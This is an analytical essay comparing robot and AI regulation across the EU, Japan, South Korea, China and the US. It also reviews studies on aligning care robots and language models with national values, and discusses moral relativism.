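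Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the act's current text. The act forbids AI that uses deceptive or manipulative techniques, or exploits people's age, disability or social situation, to distort their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also forbids systems that infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other bodily data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings, whoever uses such a system must tell the people exposed to it.

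Several of the dates have changed.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful manipulation and on emotion recognition at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI or with emotion recognition |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, replacing the directive of 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk AI, including permitted emotion recognition |
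| 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements for machinery |

The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. The printed text gives 14 January, but a correction changed the date, and the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms the later one. The regulation will also apply in Northern Ireland, under a treaty about trade and the Irish border. Belfast will therefore have different machinery rules from Liverpool because of the treaty, not because of attitudes to robots.

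The later dates come from an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that the amendment did not suspend the bans already in force. The European Union will write requirements equivalent to the AI Act's high-risk duties into the Machinery Regulation instead of applying those duties to machines directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes this as moving the protection rather than removing it.

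The move may leave a gap in the rules on manipulation. Only a few articles of the AI Act now apply to AI that counts as high-risk because it keeps a machine safe or is itself the machine, and the bans are not among them. A robot's chat program remains subject to the bans if a separate program handles collision avoidance, but if a single model does both, the manufacturer could argue that the bans do not apply. Companies are starting to build robots around single models, so one of them may try this argument. A court might well reject it, and consumer and privacy law would still protect the user.

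Europeans' values did not shift in the two years after the AI Act passed, so they can't explain why the amendment changed its rules for robots. European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The official reasons for the amendment include late technical standards, overlapping rules and the cost to companies. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the machinery change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

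### South Korea's charter and its laws

In 2007 a group that included a science-fiction writer drafted a robot ethics charter for South Korea's industry ministry. The draft describes the robot as a friend, helper and partner that obeys human orders and must not hurt people. It requires manufacturers to protect human dignity and personal information. Users must respect robots as friends of humans and must not abuse or illegally modify them.

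The draft Korean charter is the most favorable to robots of the official texts considered here. Its duty to respect robots is some evidence of a cultural standard, because it is hard to explain by liability law or trade, but the charter is a poor guide to what is distinctively Korean. It never became law, and the duties it gives robots, to obey and not to harm, closely resemble the first two of Asimov's laws, which come from American science fiction.

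South Korea's 2008 robot promotion law gave the government power to issue a robot ethics charter, meant to prevent harms such as the destruction of social order and to ensure that robots improve people's lives. The rest of the law is mostly about building an industry, through development plans, support for companies and a public robot agency. An amendment in force since November 2023 lets certified outdoor robots use pavements. The lightest can travel at up to 15 km/h, two and a half times Japan's limit. Japan has a reputation for closeness to robots, so if closeness determined these limits, we would expect Japan's to be higher.

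South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers robots only through the AI inside them. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, which includes medical devices and some other uses in healthcare. High-impact systems also need risk management and human oversight. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. Unlike the EU's act, the South Korean law has no list of forbidden practices. Its duties resemble the EU's, but its fines are too small to matter much to a large company, which suggests that the government is trying to reassure the public without slowing industry.

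### China's concern with order and attachment

China's industry ministry issued guidelines in 2023 on humanoid robots, which it considered potentially as disruptive as the smartphone. It aimed for mass production by 2025 and an internationally competitive industry by 2027. In non-binding governance guidelines published in 2024, several industry bodies in Shanghai asked manufacturers to make sure that humanoids do not threaten people's safety and to protect human dignity. They also recommended warning systems and emergency procedures.

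The stricter rules concern conversation. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public. These rules could cover companion robots that talk. The draft forbids content that endangers national security or spreads rumours that disturb economic and social order. It also forbids emotional manipulation and bars companies from designing services with the goal of replacing human contact or creating dependence. After two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user to take a break.

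Two provisions look especially cultural. Under the draft, companies should use training data that reflect "core socialist values" and traditional Chinese culture. The draft also bars services from imitating an older user's relatives. This ban may be connected to filial piety, since a machine that imitates a daughter might make it easier for the real daughter to stay away.

The first of these provisions continues the state's control over online information and has little to do with robots, since China's 2023 rules for generative AI already required services to uphold core socialist values. The ban on imitating relatives may be meant to prevent fraud, because a voice that sounds like a grandson can easily persuade someone to transfer money. Dependence is also a concern in California, which has very different traditions from China but, like China, has companies that profit from keeping lonely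 people talking. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, that they are talking to AI and should take a break.

### The United States and foreign robots

The United States has no general robot safety law. The Food and Drug Administration regulates robots used as medical devices, the Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates those sold as household goods, and the Department of Labor regulates those used in workplaces. Private standards cover much of the rest. American industry adopted the international standard for industrial robots as ANSI R15.06, according to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*. Japan has adopted the same international standard, so the two countries differ less on preventing injury than their reputations suggest.

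The most drastic rule is based on national security. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk. The category covers mobile robots such as humanoids and four-legged machines. The FCC (2026) quotes a finding by national security agencies that such robots could collect data for spying on Americans and that attackers could take control of them remotely. New models can no longer get the authorisation they need for import or sale unless the Department of War exempts them.

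According to an FCC fact sheet, people may keep robots they already own, shops may sell models that the FCC approved earlier, and federal agencies may still buy and use foreign robots. The rule applies to any robot made abroad, whatever the company's nationality or the robot's safety record. It does not apply to robots made in the United States, even if they are just as easy to hack.

This is the clearest case against a cultural cause. The same notice restricts foreign power inverters, which convert electricity from solar panels, for nearly the same reasons, and stories like Frankenstein and The Terminator don't explain a restriction on inverters. The FCC had also already listed foreign drones and routers.

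Trade protection is a more serious alternative to security as an explanation for the U.S. ban on foreign-made humanoid robots. Japan Today's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* reports that China has about 85 percent of the humanoid market. Two Chinese companies, Unitree and AGIBOT, each shipped more than 5,000 of the roughly 15,000 humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most. An analyst quoted in the article expects the ban to protect American developers from price competition, and China's foreign ministry calls it protectionism. The ban also leaves approved models on sale, which is hard to explain if spying was an urgent concern, although the FCC's list normally blocks only new approvals. Security and trade protection probably both contributed, but the published documents do not show how much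 each mattered.

### One care robot in Osaka and Lyon

Suppose a company wants to sell the same robot in Osaka and Lyon. It moves on wheels and has an arm to steady people as they stand up. It reminds its user to take her medicine, chats with her and guesses her mood from her face and voice. The company does not sell it as a medical device.

| Feature | Osaka | Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell | No general approval for care robots; an ISO 13482 certificate is optional | The manufacturer must assess risks, keep a technical file, declare conformity and attach the CE mark |
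| An arm that could trap her hand | The ISO procedure, if the company chooses it | The same procedure, because the law requires its steps |
| Behaviour that changes as it learns | The voluntary 2026 guide | It must stay within its task and space, and the company must keep records of safety decisions for a year |
| Guessing her mood at home | General privacy law | She must know about it, and high-risk duties follow in December 2027 |
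| Playing on her fears to sell an upgrade | She may be able to cancel the contract | The AI Act forbids it if significant harm is likely |

The engineers will probably build one arm for both markets, since it would make little sense to pay for a less safe Japanese version. ISO 13482 is voluntary in Europe too, but a manufacturer that follows a standard the EU has officially recognised can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The draft revision of ISO 13482 has an annex that matches its clauses to the Machinery Regulation for this purpose. In Osaka, a certificate reassures care homes and could help the company defend itself in a lawsuit.

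The Lyon and Osaka versions would differ more in their paperwork than in their design. If the robot uses machine learning for a safety function, such as recognising a hand in the way, an outside body has to examine that function before the company can sell the robot in Lyon. The company can avoid this by using a conventional sensor to stop the arm and using machine learning only for conversation. European law would then have changed the robot's design, and the company would probably put the same sensor in the Osaka model.

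Mood recognition is harder to standardise. In a private house in Lyon, the robot may read the woman's mood from her face if she knows about it. In a care home it may still do so, but it generally may not read the moods of the staff, because the home is their workplace. The company has to make the robot distinguish residents from carers or remove the function. Japan does not ban mood recognition at work, so the version sold there could report to the manager that a night worker seems irritable.

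The preamble to the EU's AI Act gives two reasons for banning emotion recognition at work: employers have power over their staff, and the technology is unreliable, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures. The preamble treats cultural differences as a reason to doubt the technology and doesn't claim that Europeans are especially private about their feelings.

Japan and the EU are closer on sales tactics than the table suggests. Since 2019, Japan's Consumer Contract Act has let people cancel some contracts if the seller stirred up the anxieties of someone whose judgment had severely declined with age. It can also apply when a seller exploits an inexperienced buyer's romantic feelings. It is unclear whether a robot's pleading counts as the seller's. Lawmakers in both places saw the same vulnerability, but Japan's law helps the buyer after the sale, while the EU's is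 meant to stop the product from being sold.

None of these safety rules determines whether the robot should tell the woman's daughter about a missed dose. Privacy law in both places restricts sharing health information without consent, except in emergencies. China's draft comes closest to an answer, because it would require companies to encourage older users to name an emergency contact and would require companies to notify that person if the user's life, health or property is in danger. A missed dose of insulin might meet that condition. If it did, and the daughter was the contact, the company would have to tell her even if the woman had asked it not to.

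### The best case for a cultural cause

The EU forbids some uses in advance, while Japan publishes guidelines. This broadly fits the contrast Jecker and Nakazawa draw between Western caution and Japanese optimism. They trace this difference to experience. *R.U.R.* appeared when European and American factory workers feared machines would replace them or turn them into machines. Mighty Atom's creator believed Japan had lost the war because it was weak in science, and he drew a robot that put science on Japan's side. People who grew up with these stories could have gone on to write the rules.

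The argument is strongest if we compare only the EU and Japan. Both have ageing populations, major robot manufacturers and strict liability for defective products, and Japan's liability law of 1994 resembles the European directive of 1985. These similarities mean that demography, industry and liability explain less of this difference than they would for countries chosen at random. Japan has also preferred guidelines for household robots since 2007, under several governments, and we would expect a cultural preference to persist in this way.

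The EU and Japan differ in more than their attitudes to robots, however, which weakens the comparison. The EU has to make one market out of 27 countries and usually does so through binding law. A Japanese ministry can invite the main manufacturers to a meeting, and it has long steered other industries by guidance too. Liability rules are also diverging, because a new EU directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. Jecker and Nakazawa themselves trace Japan's optimism about robots partly to its labour shortage. Researchers could separate feelings about robots from habits of government by checking whether Japan relies on guidelines just as much for technologies that nobody considers friendly, such as industrial chemicals. If it does, the popularity of robots explains little about how Japan regulates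 them.

Culture is a more plausible explanation for the rules on privacy and manipulation, though here the difference is within the West. The legal scholar James Whitman argued in 2004 that Europeans see privacy mainly as a matter of dignity, while Americans see it mainly as freedom from the state. This would help explain why the EU restricts employers' use of robots that read faces, while American security agencies worry about which government receives the images. The difference is older than social robots, so their manufacturers cannot have caused it. Lawmakers can still partly bridge such differences when they have a reason to. Japan agreed to extra safeguards for Europeans' data so that companies could transfer it freely, and in 2019 the EU and Japan recognised each other's data protection as equivalent.

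## Robots and language models adjusted to a country's values

The law in Osaka and Lyon leaves most of a care robot's manners to its manufacturer. The company could make culture a setting, so that the same machine treated a missed dose as a family matter in one country and a private matter in another. Engineers have tried four ways of doing this:

- Experts write down what people from a culture tend to prefer, and the robot looks it up.
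- A prompt, the text that a language model reads before it answers, names the country.
- The prompt also gives examples of local norms.
- Developers fine-tune the model, which means training a finished model further, on answers that people in the country gave to surveys.

An operator can edit the experts' notes or the prompt in minutes. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so its effects are harder to inspect and undo.

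### Cultural knowledge written by hand

CARESSES, a project led by the University of Genoa and jointly funded by the European Union and Japan, began in 2017. It tried to make the humanoid robot Pepper "culturally competent", a nursing term for care that takes a patient's culture into account. Nursing researchers wrote guidelines on matters such as greetings, food and religious practice, and engineers turned them into a three-layer knowledge base. One layer held general concepts, such as breakfast; another held estimates of how likely people from a given culture were to like or do something; and the third held what the robot had learned about the individual. If the robot guessed that an English resident wanted tea and she asked for coffee, her answer replaced the guess.

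Chris Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022) tested the system in care homes in England and Japan. They randomly assigned residents to three groups. One group had a Pepper with the full cultural system, another had a Pepper with a more limited version, and the third received its usual care. Each resident in the first two groups had the robot for up to 18 hours over two weeks. Only 33 residents completed the trial, about 11 per group.

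Emotional wellbeing, measured with a standard health questionnaire, changed more favorably in the group with the full system than in the group with usual care (p = .019). The two robot groups combined also did better on this measure than the usual-care group (p = .031). Residents with either robot became slightly less lonely, but neither this difference nor the change in physical health was significant.

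The trial is modest evidence that two weeks with a talking robot cheers people up. It does not show that the cultural knowledge helped, because the residents with usual care had no robot. Only comparing the two robots could show that, and the trial was too small for it. With 11 people in each group, researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.25 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect for a change in how a robot makes conversation.

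When knowledge is written by hand, a nurse can read an entry and correct it, but somebody has to write the entries for every culture. Language models seem to offer a shortcut, because their training data already includes a great deal about most countries.

### How the Moral Machine scores a country

Researchers need a record of a country's values to test whether a model follows them. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) takes its record from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million choices between groups that differed in number, age, social status and other features.

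Because the features varied at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. For group size, they calculated how much more likely people in a country were to spare the larger group than the smaller one. In Japan the difference was about 37 percentage points (0.374). In a choice between two groups, that means sparing the larger one about 69% of the time and the smaller one 31%.

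The project's website then rescales these differences across 117 countries:

score = (country's preference − weakest preference) / (strongest preference − weakest preference)

The country with the weakest preference scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1. Ng and Kasneci use the scores of four countries.

| Preference for sparing | United States | Mexico | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
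| More people | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Younger people | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Higher-status people | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means that it had the weakest preference for sparing more people among the ranked countries, though people there still favoured the larger group in 69 choices out of 100. A score of 0.50 is the midpoint between the two extremes. Ng and Kasneci incorrectly describe it as the median country, and it does not mean that people were evenly split. In all 130 countries for which the project published estimates, people on average favoured the larger group, the younger people and those of higher status.

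The scores also come from volunteers who found the website in 2016 and 2017, so they may not represent their countries well.

### Whom the robot helps first

Ng and Kasneci turned the three preferences into nine scenarios in which a robot must choose whom to help first. For example, a care robot has time for one therapy session and must choose between a group of three residents with dementia and one resident with dementia. A companion robot can calm either an autistic ten-year-old or a grandparent with dementia before it shuts down for the night. A rehabilitation robot can treat either a chief executive or a homeless patient. The harm of waiting is meant to be similar on both sides, and nobody else is available to help.

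They gave the scenarios to GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, in English for the United States, Spanish for Mexico, Chinese for China and Japanese for Japan. (The identifier in their appendix, "deepseek-chat", belonged to DeepSeek's V3 model, so the second model may not have been R1.) They used four kinds of prompt. The first only described the scenario, and the second also named the country and requested decisions that reflected local values. The third added a request to reason step by step, and the fourth added examples of local norms. Each model answered every version 100 times, for a total of 57,600 decisions (9 scenarios × 4 countries × 4 prompts × 4 models × 100).

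The audit does not test whether a model helps the larger group as often as people in a country would spare it, since a car crash and a therapy session are too different for that. It tests whether the model puts the countries in the right order. If Americans have a stronger preference for the larger group than the Japanese do, the model should choose the larger group more often in the American version. The measure is Kendall's tau:

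tau = (pairs of countries in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Four countries make six pairs. The table shows three invented models and how often, out of 100, each helps the larger group.

| Country | Moral Machine score | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.68 | 90 | 100 | 4 |
| Mexico | 0.53 | 95 | 100 | 3 |
| China | 0.21 | 70 | 100 | 2 |
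| Japan | 0.00 | 60 | 100 | 1 |
| **tau** | | **0.67** | **0** | **1** |

Model X gets only one pair wrong, because it favours the larger group more in Mexico than in the United States, so its tau is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. Model Y gives the same answer everywhere, so all six pairs are tied and its tau is 0 / 6 = 0. Model Z has a perfect score although it almost always helps the smaller group, whereas people in all four countries preferred to help the larger one. So tau measures whether a model distinguishes between countries, but a high value does not mean that people there would approve of its choices. It also does not measure the size of a difference. A model that chose the larger group 51 times in one country and 50 times in another would get full credit for that pair, even though the gap could easily be due to chance.

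Across all the tests, tau was +0.086, which means the models got about 74 more of the 864 pairs right than wrong. Mistral Large did best (+0.315), followed by Gemini (+0.069), GPT-4o (+0.009) and DeepSeek (−0.051).

GPT-4o's result was low largely because it behaved like Model Y. In 83 percent of its results on group size, it did not distinguish between the countries. Across all models, 52 percent of the sets of 100 runs produced the same decision every time.

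On average, tau was about +0.05 whether or not the prompt named the country. Step-by-step reasoning made the models less rigid but lowered tau to −0.079. Only examples of local norms clearly helped, raising tau to +0.319. The average for the other three prompts is about +0.01, so nearly all of the small positive result comes from the examples. The researchers had written those examples to match the Moral Machine scores, so the prompt partly contained the answer. The examples greatly improved the results on status and age but worsened those on group size.

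Ng and Kasneci also conclude that the models were calibrated nearly twice as well for English and Spanish as for Chinese and Japanese. They count a result as well calibrated if the model mostly ranks the country correctly relative to the other three and favours the same side as the country's population. About 31 percent of the English results and 32 percent of the Spanish met both criteria, compared with 19 percent of the Chinese and 17 percent of the Japanese.

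This gap depends heavily on the second condition. By order alone, the shares are 39 percent for English, 40 for Spanish, 37 for Chinese and 44 for Japanese, so Japanese has the highest share. China and Japan have the weakest preferences on all three measures. A model that correctly weakens its preference to match theirs is therefore more likely to fall below 50 in 100 and favour the other side. The audit shows that the models often chose the wrong side in Chinese and Japanese, but it is weak evidence that they had learned less about China and Japan.

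The model and the scenario often mattered more than the country. In the American version of the status scenarios, DeepSeek chose the higher-status person 3 percent of the time and Gemini 90 percent. GPT-4o tended to favour a homeless patient over a chief executive, but a celebrity over an ordinary traveller who needed the same ticket.

The researchers acknowledge several of the test's weaknesses. Each combination of preference and setting had only one scenario, so a quirk in one story could look like a moral tendency. The first option was always the larger, younger or higher-status side. The researchers checked whether this mattered by subtracting the same amount from every result, which can hardly change the order of the countries. They cannot verify that preferences about who should die carry over to who should get therapy. The four models date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones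 have replaced them.

### Naming the country to newer models

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four newer models, though not the newest, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked the models 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 combinations of language and country, none involving Japan. They compared a prompt in the country's language that did not name the country with three that did. One said the user was from the country, another told the model to answer as if it were from there, and the third asked it to predict how someone from there would answer.

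For each question, the researchers measured the distance between the model's answer and the spread of human answers, from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 started at about 0.34. Telling it where the user came from closed only 2 percent of this gap, while asking it to role-play closed 9 percent and asking it to predict closed 21 percent. No model could have closed the gap completely, because one answer cannot match a population whose members disagree. Claude improved by about 6 percent with all three prompts.

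A care robot's situation most resembles that of a model that knows only its user's country, for example Jordan. GPT-5.4 could predict Jordanian answers fairly well when asked to, but mostly did not adopt them for a Jordanian user. That is not obviously a fault, since people who mention their nationality are not usually asking for the national opinion. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on how far a model should adapt.

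The models did best on topics where countries clearly differ, especially religion, and worst on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated trust in India and failed to predict China's unusually high trust. This is a serious weakness in a care robot, because people's willingness to involve doctors and officials depends partly on trust.

Advice may reveal values that survey questions miss. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three models for help with ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or whether an eldest child should move abroad. Other language models rated the 840 answers from 1 (group-minded) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with survey answers from the user's country. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The exception was Japan, where the advice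 was 0.43 points more group-minded than people's survey answers.

Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models have absorbed an outdated stereotype of Japan, which is plausible given how often writers describe the Japanese as devoted to harmony. But the study estimates a country's individualism from a few survey questions on topics such as divorce and religion, and this measure places Japan (4.07) far above the United States (3.52), a ranking few researchers would accept. The two scales also may not share a zero point, so a gap of 0.76 may partly reflect how the study constructed them. Japan's difference from the other countries is more informative than the average gap, though it depends on the same doubtful ranking.

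There is little good evidence that a company can avoid these problems by buying a model from the country where it sells its robots. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, put Hofstede's questions to two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both resembled the United States more than China, even when the researchers asked in Chinese and named China in the prompt. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared small models from the United States, Poland and China. The Chinese model matched Chinese people worse than any of the three models matched any other country in the study. In the tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, a model built for Arabic was worse than all four general models at predicting the answers of Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans.

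### Fine-tuning on survey answers

If prompts are too weak, developers can train a model on the survey answers themselves. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They then asked the models to answer as particular people, described by traits such as country, sex, age and education. They measured *alignment*, which was how close the answers came to those of the real people, and *diversity*, which was how much the answers differed between countries.

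Fine-tuning improved every model's alignment by about 2 to 12 points out of 100, but it also made the models' answers much less diverse. The models' diversity scores were between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterwards, compared with 37.9 for the real respondents. Respondents used an average of 3.6 different options per question, while most of the fine-tuned models used fewer than 1.6.

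A model can improve its average score by giving nearly everyone the most common answer. If 60 percent of people choose one option, a model that always chooses it is right 60 percent of the time without using any information about individuals. The fine-tuned models did not do even this consistently. In the real survey, 54 percent of respondents said they trusted people of another nationality somewhat. Nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time, although the majority's answer would have scored better on the study's measure.

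Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a small part of the network, but they say their analysis does not prove the cause. They also tested only one fine-tuning method, which trains the model to copy given answers. Methods that reward preferred answers might produce different results.

Narrower training can shift a model's worst errors to a different group. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned a Polish model on the five groups it had represented worst. Its measured bias fell by 17 percent, and it represented all five groups better. But its worst errors shifted from older Americans to older Chinese people. A manufacturer that checked only the groups it had set out to help would have missed this.

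### What a country says about a person

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, examined which people language models agree with. They compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey from 29 European countries and Israel. They scored each person's agreement with each model from 0 to 1 and tested how well country and 15 social characteristics, such as income, education and religion, predicted these scores.

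The models matched Sweden best and Bulgaria worst. The two countries' average scores were 0.09 apart, a larger gap than any single social characteristic produced. The gap barely shrank when the researchers reweighted each country to have the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics, so differences in the make-up of the populations did not explain it.

But country alone accounted for only 7 to 28 percent of the differences between individuals, depending on the model. Country and all 15 characteristics together accounted for 28 to 43 percent. So even a robot given its user's nationality, age, income, education and religion could account for less than half of the variation in how well the model's answers suit different users.

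The models' answers also matched those of financially comfortable, highly educated people more closely than those of poorer, less educated people in the same survey. Adjusting a robot to a country's values would not correct this and might hide it, because the robot could match the national average better while still misjudging the residents of a home for people on low incomes.

For most models, country mattered less when Wightman and colleagues used only questions about abstract personal values and left out those about issues such as climate change and European integration. National differences in opinion on such issues may reflect a country's politics and media as much as its people's deeper values.

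### A migrant, a dissenter and a chief executive

Suppose a man born in Morocco has lived in France for fifty years and is now in a care home in Lyon. If the manufacturer sets his robot to French values, the robot will follow an average in which people like him are a small minority, while Moroccan values would come from people living in a country he left half a century ago, most of them much younger than he is. The language he speaks does not determine which country to choose either. When Wedgwood and colleagues changed only the language of the question, the answers of three of the four models moved slightly further from those of people who speak that language.

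Migration itself may be a poor guide to what he wants. In the European survey, people from non-Western migrant families agreed with the models only about 0.007 less on average than those from Western migrant families. Religion mattered more, with Muslims 0.035 below the overall average. But the robot has no information about whether he is religious, and inferring it from his birthplace would be insulting.

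CARESSES handles this case better than a national setting does. It recruited people in England who identified with Indian culture, so it did not equate culture with location. The robot also replaced its first guess with what a resident told it. At breakfast it can ask the resident what he would like. This is harder if he has dementia and cannot say, but his family or the staff who know him are still a better source than a survey.

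The dissenter is someone who belongs to the majority culture and disagrees with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of older people in a country would want the robot to tell their daughter about a missed dose and 40 percent would not. A robot that always follows the majority satisfies 60 people in 100. One might try to be fairer to the minority by making the robot reproduce the national spread of opinion, so that it tells the daughter in 60 percent of cases, chosen at random. That is actually worse, because it satisfies only

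0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

or 52 people in 100. The diversity that fine-tuned models lose is important when they simulate a population, but restoring it would not help an individual user. She needs a robot that does what she asks even if most people in her country would ask for something else.

Fine-tuning a model towards one side of a cultural value can damage its ability to answer according to the other. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models towards one side of a value, such as individualism, and then told them to answer according to the opposite side. At first the models could follow instructions to take either side, but as training continued they increasingly gave the trained answer regardless of the instruction. In most failures, the model could no longer recognise which answer fitted the other side. It seldom recognised the right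 answer but did not give it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability while mostly keeping the new default.

This training was deliberately more one-sided than companies' usual training, so commercial models will not necessarily fail in the same way. But a manufacturer that fine-tunes a robot for Japan should check that it still obeys a Japanese woman who wants her family kept out of her affairs. In the missed-medicine case, the mother has already said what she wants. A national average might help a robot guess her wishes if nobody had asked her, but it is a poor reason to override what she said.

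The chief executive is a harder case because the majority's preference may be the problem. People in every country in the Moral Machine data tended to spare those of higher status. A robot that followed that preference would give the therapy session to the executive more often than to the homeless patient, and more so in Mexico than in Japan. A robot that always treated the homeless patient first would have a tau of zero, and one that tossed a coin would also have a tau of zero on average. The audit counts a lack of difference between countries, which it calls "gradient erasure", as a sign of cultural blindness, but in a hospital that is supposed to ignore wealth, it is a sign that the robot is working properly.

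Ng and Kasneci present the scores as "descriptive baselines", not as a recommendation that robots favour executives, and warn that they may reflect existing power structures within countries more than informed agreement. They also note that local preferences can conflict with rights and anti-discrimination law. In their view, the audit should help regulators and the organisations that use robots decide when to impose a universal rule, when to adapt to local norms and when to leave the decision to a human. Wedgwood and colleagues similarly warn against treating survey answers as a social ideal or using them to stereotype individuals. An audit of this kind cannot establish whether a majority's preference carries any moral weight.

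The audit's scenario also rules out the most sensible responses, because the robot cannot call anyone, divide the session or postpone it. A real rehabilitation ward could tell its robot to treat whoever has waited longest and to ask a therapist if two patients arrive at once.

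## Whether the aims of alignment depend on culture

Anyone who wants a hospital robot to ignore wealth, even where most people would favour the chief executive, is assuming that a national majority can be wrong about robots. Many writers who stress cultural differences would dispute that. Their argument has three steps:

1. Cultures hold different standards for robots.
2. No neutral standard ranks these standards.
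3. So what counts as an aligned robot differs from culture to culture.

### Why the conclusion does not follow

Step 1 is descriptive contingency. The evidence for it is patchy, but some differences look real. For example, Chinese participants wanted to feel connected with AI much more than European American participants did. Even if we accept step 1, step 3 is ambiguous. If "counts as aligned" means that people regard the robot as aligned, step 3 repeats step 1. If it means that the robot does what it ought to do, step 3 is normative contingency, which is a much stronger claim.

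In *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, a chapter of an ethics textbook, the American philosopher James Rachels argues that moral disagreement between cultures does not prove that there is no objective right or wrong. He retells a story from Herodotus about King Darius of Persia, who asked some Greeks what it would take for them to eat their dead fathers. The Greeks, who burned their dead, were horrified. So were the Callatians, who ate theirs, when Darius asked what it would take for them to burn the bodies. Rachels replies that the two groups' beliefs about the customs do not settle whether either custom is objectively right or wrong. Some societies have believed that the earth is flat, but that does not make its shape a matter of opinion. He adds that relativism could still be true, although this argument for it fails.

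Adding a premise can make the argument valid. *James Rachels*, a University of Maryland teaching outline of the chapter, includes a version with the premise that if cultures have different moral codes, there is no objective truth in morality. But anyone who doubted the conclusion will doubt this premise too.

Step 2 does not by itself support the rule "follow the local standard". People usually defend step 2 by pointing out that every standard comes from some culture, but the number zero also came from particular cultures, and it works everywhere. A standard might also rule out a few bad codes without being able to rank all the others. Even if step 2 were true, it might just mean that no standard has any authority, in which case manufacturers could do as they liked. To reach the rule, one has to add that robots everywhere ought to follow local standards, which is itself a universal moral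 claim.

Engineers can also confuse what a culture accepts with what is right. *Culturally-attuned AI* proposes that AI systems learn values from the culture in which they operate rather than from a universal code, because what is acceptable in one culture may not be acceptable in another. This is a sensible way to make robots less rude if "acceptable" means "accepted". But if it means "right", the proposal implies that a robot that learns from a household that bullies the grandmother has learned the right way to treat her. *Is Information Ethics Culture-Relative* (Brey, 2007) avoids this confusion by first examining how attitudes to privacy and intellectual property differ between cultures, then asking separately whether moral claims need a different justification in each.

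Rachels also points out that if a society's code determined what is right there, as simple relativism holds, nobody inside or outside the society could criticise the code, and a reformer would by definition be wrong until the society adopted her view. A woman who wanted her robot to keep her secrets would then be mistaken if most people in her country disagreed.

### Stronger kinds of relativism

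Gilbert Harman gave a more careful account in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975). He thinks morality arises when people reach an implicit agreement about how to treat each other. Saying that it was wrong of someone to do something only makes sense in relation to such an agreement, much as calling an animal large only makes sense in relation to other animals. Harman imagines a contented employee of a murder syndicate who has no reason to spare his victims. Harman thinks we can call this man an enemy and try to stop him, but that it would be odd to say he morally ought not to kill.

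To support this, Harman notes that most people think the duty not to harm others is much stronger than the duty to help them. He explains this as a bargain in which rich and poor both gain from a ban on harm, but the rich agree only to a weak duty to help because they would give more help than they received.

Harman claims that relativism best explains the moral judgments people make. He doesn't infer it merely from their disagreement, so Rachels's criticism does not apply to this argument. But his theory gives little support to national settings for robots, because the moral agreements it describes need not follow borders. A family or a profession can have its own, and a Moroccan-born man in a Lyon care home may be party to several. Such agreements also reflect bargaining power, and a frail woman who depends on her daughter has very little. Even if moralities do come about through bargaining,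 that is a poor reason to build the result into her robot.

The philosopher David Wong defends what he calls pluralistic relativism in *Natural Moralities* (2006). He regards moralities as human creations that serve to help people cooperate and lead worthwhile lives. These functions, together with human nature, limit which moralities are adequate. For example, any adequate morality needs some norm of reciprocity, because few people keep helping others who never help them. People must also be able to justify it to those who live under it without relying on falsehoods. Many moralities fail these conditions, but several meet them. Of these, one may put relationships and community first and another individual rights, and no further fact makes either the single true morality.

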